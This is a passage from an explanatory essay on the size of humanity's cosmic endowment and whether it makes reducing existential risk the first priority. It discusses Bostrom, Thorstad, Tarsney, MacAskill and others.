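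The second is to find a larger source of energy than starlight. A star turns less than 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime, and most matter isn't in stars. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* gives 2.3 × 10^52 kilograms as the total mass within range of the fastest probes, about 85% of it dark matter. Turning all of it into energy would yield about 100,000 times as much as the starlight in Box 7, or about 15,000 times as much from ordinary matter alone. Nobody knows how to do this. Krauss and Starkman imagine machines that make tiny black holes, which would quickly evaporate into radiation.

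The third is to run the computers colder, so that each erasure takes less energy. A Dyson sphere must get rid of as much heat as it collects, and at room temperature it needs to be about as wide as the Earth's orbit to do that. Running at 30 degrees above absolute zero would allow ten times as many erasures, but the sphere would have to be a hundred times wider because colder surfaces radiate far less. The alternative is to wait for the universe to cool.

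### The upper limit

Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, calculated the most computing that any civilization could do in one place. Its machines spread outwards at close to the speed of light, convert the matter they meet into radiation and send it home. The accelerating expansion of the universe limits the energy it can collect in two ways. Radiation can return only from within half the distance to the horizon, which leaves an eighth of the volume. The radiation also loses energy as space stretches, so on average only an eighth of the energy arrives. The civilization therefore collects 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

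The temperature also has a practical lower limit. In an accelerating universe, the horizon emits extremely faint radiation at about 2.7 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero, and keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. Dividing the energy by the Landauer limit at this temperature gives a maximum of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that all the matter in the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, which is nearly the same number, perhaps by coincidence.

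The limit is about 10^35 times Bostrom's 10^85 operations. Extra energy accounts for three of those 35 orders of magnitude and the lower temperature for the other 32. At Box 7's number of operations per life, the limit would allow about 4 × 10^92 lives. People living separate lives in distant galaxies would not need to pool their energy or results, so the endowment as a whole could perform somewhat more operations than this limit. In 2013, Bostrom gave a figure of 10^121 operations for a civilization that saves all the accessible mass and energy until the universe has cooled.

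### Is it worth waiting?

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković built an explanation of the Fermi paradox on this idea in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Advanced aliens may exist but be aestivating, or lying dormant through a hot period as some animals do in summer. The temperature of the radiation that fills space halves each time cosmic distances double, and it will reach its minimum in about 1.4 trillion years. A joule will then be enough for 10^30 times as many erasures as it is today. The mass of the Earth alone could then power more computing than the whole observable universe could at present.

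The full gain is probably out of reach. Below about 10^−8 degrees, further cooling no longer reduces errors, because quantum effects cause most of them. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. Computers also warm themselves, so they would have to work very slowly. Sandberg and his co-authors estimate that a single supercluster would allow 10^93 erasures at 10^−8 degrees. Near the temperature floor it would allow 10^115, but the civilization would have to pause for 10^17 years after each erasure. Even 10^93, the more realistic figure, is 100 million times the computing that Bostrom allows for the whole endowment.

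In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue that a civilization has no reason to wait. They say that erasure uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system falls short of complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of data, whatever the temperature of the sky. A civilization with a hot object and a cold one can run a heat engine between them to power the erasures and put the resulting disorder into the cold object. The civilization still has both objects, so it has lost nothing it could have used better later.

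Waiting helps only if the disorder has to go into the background radiation, from which nobody can recover it. Bennett and colleagues accept that this will eventually happen, once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. From then on, the number of further erasures it can perform grows as the background radiation cools. But that point is extremely far in the future, and until then a civilization can compute as much as it likes without losing the later gain.

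The reply by Bennett and colleagues undermines the explanation of the Fermi paradox more than it shrinks the endowment. By their standard, the machines in Box 7 are also wasteful, because each Dyson sphere radiates 10^26 watts of waste heat into open space, which they say a far-sighted civilization should avoid. They caution that both sides treat the background radiation as an unlimited heat sink. Both arguments may fail if a civilization can reach only a finite number of its photons.

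### Checking the teardrops

Bostrom's image of tears refilling the oceans can be checked with the same kind of arithmetic. A hundred billion billion millennia is 10^23 years, or about 3 × 10^30 seconds. The oceans hold about 1.3 × 10^18 cubic metres of water, so refilling them every second for that long takes 4 × 10^48 cubic metres. Dividing this among 10^58 lives gives each a tear of 0.4 microlitres, less than a millimetre across.

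A real teardrop is much bigger. If each tear were 50 microlitres, about the size of a drop from an eyedropper, the tears would refill the oceans every second for about 10^25 years, around a hundred times longer than Bostrom wrote. Even if each emulation needed a thousand times as much computation as he assumed, the tears would last for 10^22 years.

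## Does the size of the endowment make reducing existential risk the first priority?

Bostrom counted these lives to support a claim about priorities. He argues that the future could be so large that reducing existential risk matters more than almost anything else an altruist could do. His argument has four premises:

1. The future could contain an enormous number of lives worth living.
2. The value of lives adds up. Two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, no matter when they take place or whether the people exist yet.
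3. People alive today can change the probability that this future comes about.
4. We should choose the option with the highest expected value. To find it, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.

Estimates of the endowment support only the claim that the future could be enormous. Bostrom (2003) thinks the argument for putting existential risk first still works if only some significant part of value adds up. Diversity, for example, might also matter and grow more slowly than the population. He also allows some discounting of the future, but a constant annual rate would defeat the argument. At 1% a year, 10^58 lives that began 14,000 years from now would together count for less than one life today, and reaching the nearest large galaxy would take at least about 2.5 million years.

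### Safety or speed?

In 2003 Bostrom calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth delaying space colonization by more than 10 million years, since a delay that long would waste less than 1% of the stars' lifetime output. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses one part in 5 billion of the endowment, which puts the break-even delay at about 50 million years. The number of lives the endowment could support doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction.

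This comparison counts people who will never exist if humanity dies out. On a person-affecting view, we owe concern mainly to people who exist now or will exist anyway, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills or harms. Bostrom calculated that, on this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003. That would be a huge disaster, but comparable in scale to poverty and disease.

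Speed matters more on this view if medical breakthroughs might keep some of today's people alive long enough to enjoy a colonized universe, because anyone who dies of old age first would miss it. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of such breakthroughs below 1%.

He returned to this view in a working paper on when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone. It still raises life expectancy if:

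(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%, or below 33% if the technology added only 20 years. When Bostrom assumes that AI becomes safer over time, the best choice is often to delay by months or a few years.

Someone who counts all possible future people would judge the launch very differently. Launching at a 97% risk would give up nearly all of the endowment's expected value to avoid a delay that would lose almost none of it. Bostrom left that perspective for future work. In the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct.

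### A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point

Bostrom's best-known statement of the stakes comes from his 2013 paper. He gave his estimate of 10^52 future lives only a 1% chance of being correct. Even so, he wrote, reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That is 10^20 lives, but his inputs give a much larger figure:

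- 10^52 lives × 1% = 10^50 expected lives
- 10^−9 × 10^−9 × 10^−2 = 10^−20, the reduction in risk
- 10^50 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

The printed figure is ten billion times too low, so the mistake doesn't weaken his conclusion. A much smaller endowment wouldn't weaken it either. With Box 7's figure of 10^35 biological humans, the same calculation gives 10^13 lives, which is still ten thousand times a billion.

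Bostrom derives from this a rule he calls maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and says that other moral ends exist. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Since we can never rule out extinction, following maximin would mean acting as if it were imminent and enjoying the time we had left.

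### What if the danger never passes?

Bostrom multiplies a small reduction in risk by the value of everything the future could hold. This makes sense only if humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, is likely to survive the later ones. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad works out what happens otherwise, for example if the risk of extinction is 20% in every century and every century is worth the same.

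- The chance of surviving one century is 0.8, two centuries 0.64, three centuries 0.512, and so on.
- These chances add up to 4, so humanity can expect four more centuries.
- Halving this century's risk to 10% raises the total to 4.5.

If existential risk is r in every century, the expected future is (1 − r)/r centuries long. Cutting this century's risk by some fraction adds that fraction of a century, so eliminating it adds only one century. At 20% per century, the chance of lasting a billion years is about 1 in 10^969,000, so an endowment of 10^58 lives adds practically nothing to the expected value.

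The gain is larger if later centuries are worth more, as they would be if settlers spread through space. Thorstad considers a case in which value grows with the cube of time, like the volume of an expanding sphere. Even then, making this century safer gains us less if we think the future is more dangerous. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 present centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 75 billion if it is 0.02%.

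Continuing risk can also change how a real program compares with other uses of money. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, re-examines a proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting biological risk by 1%. One of the original estimates put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. With a total existential risk of 20% per century, the program's cost per year of life rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the program lowers risk only in this century, the cost rises to at least $35,000. But at a total risk of 1% per century, the original estimate hardly changes as long as the program's effect lasts.

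Defenders of Bostrom's argument usually reply that we live in a "time of perils", and that risk will fall sharply if we get through it. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century from then on, and that every century has the same value. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of a century.

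Thorstad doubts that settling space would end the danger soon enough. It would protect us from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the natural existential risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total at one in six. Most of the total comes from human activity, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could follow colonists to Mars. The distance between stars would give more protection, but only after many millennia. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI could instead end the danger by putting civilization under the control of a single capable agent. Such an agent would be close to the wise singleton Bostrom had in mind when he wrote Box 7.

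To have a better than one-in-three chance of lasting through the 32 billion years of Box 7's typical star, humanity would need a risk below about one in 300 million per century. The argument for putting existential risk first doesn't require us to expect such extraordinary safety. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if humanity has almost no chance of ever reaching near-zero risk. Suppose we give humanity a one-in-a-million chance of using the whole endowment if it survives two centuries at 20% risk each. Lowering this century's risk to 19% raises the chance of surviving both from 64% to 64.8%, which adds 8 × 10^49 expected lives.

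### Does our influence fade?

Even if we prevent extinction now, the effect may not last. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney models this for a program that prevents extinction during the next thousand years. The program's effect ends if humanity later dies out anyway, or if another civilization would have settled the stars in humanity's place. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate of r per year, so the chance that the program still matters after t years is e^(−rt).

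He then compares spending $1 million on public health with spending it on reducing existential risk. The public health programs would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, so $1 million lowers it by 2 × 10^−14. He also assumes that settlers expand at a tenth of the speed of light and that 300 million people live around each star. On these deliberately cautious assumptions, reducing existential risk does more good if r is below 0.000135 per year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity never leaves the Solar System, r has to be below about one in 800,000 per century. Tarsney finds the first limit plausible and the second extremely demanding.

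In this model, the benefit of reducing risk depends heavily on the size of the endowment. If each star supports 10^25 emulations, as in Bostrom's 2003 estimate, the benefit grows by more than fifteen orders of magnitude. By Tarsney's formula, that grant would then do more good even if we expected one of these nullifying events every century. Such a future may dominate the calculation even for someone who considers it very unlikely. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future is robust for people who maximize expected value, but that it may depend on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

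### Betting on tiny probabilities

Bostrom himself described the trouble with such bets in a 2009 story called "Pascal's Mugging". An unarmed mugger asks a man for his wallet and promises to return with a fantastic reward. However little the man believes him, the mugger can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet is the better bet. Philosophers call it fanaticism when a tiny probability of a huge reward determines a choice in this way.

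Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, treats Bostrom's billionth of a billionth as a practical case of the same problem. He thinks it is reasonable either to take such a long shot or to decline it. Instead of maximizing expected value, he proposes ruling out only options that are stochastically dominated. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. A sure gain and a long shot at a fortune don't dominate each other, so the rule permits either.

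This looks too weak to guide ordinary decisions, but Tarsney adds that we are unsure how much value the world will contain regardless of what we do. Once we include enough of this uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value often dominates. Dominance is much harder to achieve when the option's advantage comes from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. People would therefore have to take ordinary good bets but could refuse the mugger.

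Much of the case for reducing existential risk survives this objection. If the risk this century is anywhere near Ord's one in six, humanity as a whole could plausibly lower it by a percentage point, which is too large a probability to count as Pascal's mugging. The objection applies more to individual donors. On Tarsney's cautious figures, $1 million has a 2 × 10^−14 chance of making the difference, though he cites a more optimistic estimate that implies one in ten million.

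Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, objects to what this reasoning could excuse. Torres imagines a choice between two buttons, one that saves a billion people from electrocution and one that lowers existential risk by a barely noticeable amount. Bostrom's arithmetic implies that we should press the second. Torres also quotes an earlier essay in which Bostrom called disasters such as the Second World War "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

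One reply is that nobody will face such a choice, because a billion deaths would change existential risk by far more than 10^−20. Bostrom makes a similar point about saving a billion lives, but he leaves open whether the effect on risk would be good or bad. This reply also implies that the deaths matter mainly for their side effects, which is much of what Torres objects to. A better reply is that people have rights that a gain in expected value cannot override. Bostrom's description of maxipok as a rule of thumb is compatible with this second reply, but accepting it means giving up the premise that we should always maximize expected value.

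### Would a larger future be a better one?

Bostrom ends Box 7 by stressing that we must make sure these "truly are tears of joy". The same stars could power 10^58 miserable lives, so the size of the endowment tells us how much is at stake but not whether the future will be good. Bostrom considered it a modest assumption that future lives would be worth living, since people commonly think this of most lives today and an advanced civilization could probably provide decent conditions. But such a civilization might not provide them, especially for emulations whose owners control everything they experience.

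The amount of suffering needed to outweigh the happiness in the future depends on how we weigh the two. If one life in ten were miserable, and its misery counted ten times as much as the happiness of a good life, the total would be slightly negative. A larger endowment would then make the future worse. Maxipok partly accounts for this, because Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes futures in which humanity survives but goes irreparably wrong. But a person who expects such futures to outweigh the good ones would still have no reason to prevent extinction for the sake of future lives.

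A future can also be good and still fall far short of what was possible. In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues for improving the futures in which we survive. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) approximates the expected value of the future as the chance of surviving this century multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. If the chance of survival is 80% and survivors can expect 10% of the best possible value, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible.

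- At present, the future is worth 80% × 10% = 8% of the best possible.
- With certain survival, it would be worth 10%.
- With the same risk but the best possible outcome for survivors, it would be worth 80%.

The possible gain from improving the future is 36 times the gain from securing it. MacAskill thinks improving it is probably harder, and he and Trammell conclude that the two are comparable priorities. Maxipok doesn't count the gain from improving the future because it treats every outcome without a catastrophe as equally OK.

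The size of the endowment matters much less if each additional life adds less value than the one before. If value grew with the logarithm of the number of lives, a future with 10^58 lives would be only 3.6 times as good as one with 10^16, Bostrom's figure for a billion people living on Earth for a billion years. If the value of each life were simply added up, it would be 10^42 times as good. Bostrom could reply that the larger future would still be vastly better if even a hundredth of value added up without limit. Someone who thinks all value has diminishing returns would reject that premise, and would have little reason to care whether humanity got the whole endowment or a single galaxy.

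### Beyond the endowment

The computer engineer Wei Dai has asked whether our universe's endowment might be too small to care about. He imagines an altruist who values all possible lives equally and an egoist, neither of whom knows how much computing the universe allows. The altruist would agree to give the egoist more influence in a small universe in exchange for more influence in a vastly larger one, where nearly all the possible lives would be. Physics now suggests that our universe is small, so perhaps we should act as if our altruistic side had made that deal and give our other values more weight. But nobody made the deal, and many people would not feel bound by it. In a later post, "Beyond Astronomical Waste", Dai looks for ways in which our choices might affect much larger universes.

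Infinite value causes a deeper problem. Bostrom discussed it as an objection to his own argument in *Astronomical stakes* (2015). In his 2026 paper, he notes that once we consider more exotic possibilities, people may have infinite expected lifespans with or without superintelligence. If both options have infinite expected value, we cannot choose between them by comparing their totals. If only one does, Tarsney points out that any chance of infinite value outweighs any finite value, including that of 10^58 lives. Thorstad doubts that we could bring about infinite value, because we can reach only a finite region of space. But a person who maximizes expected value would have to be completely certain that we couldn't before ignoring the possibility.
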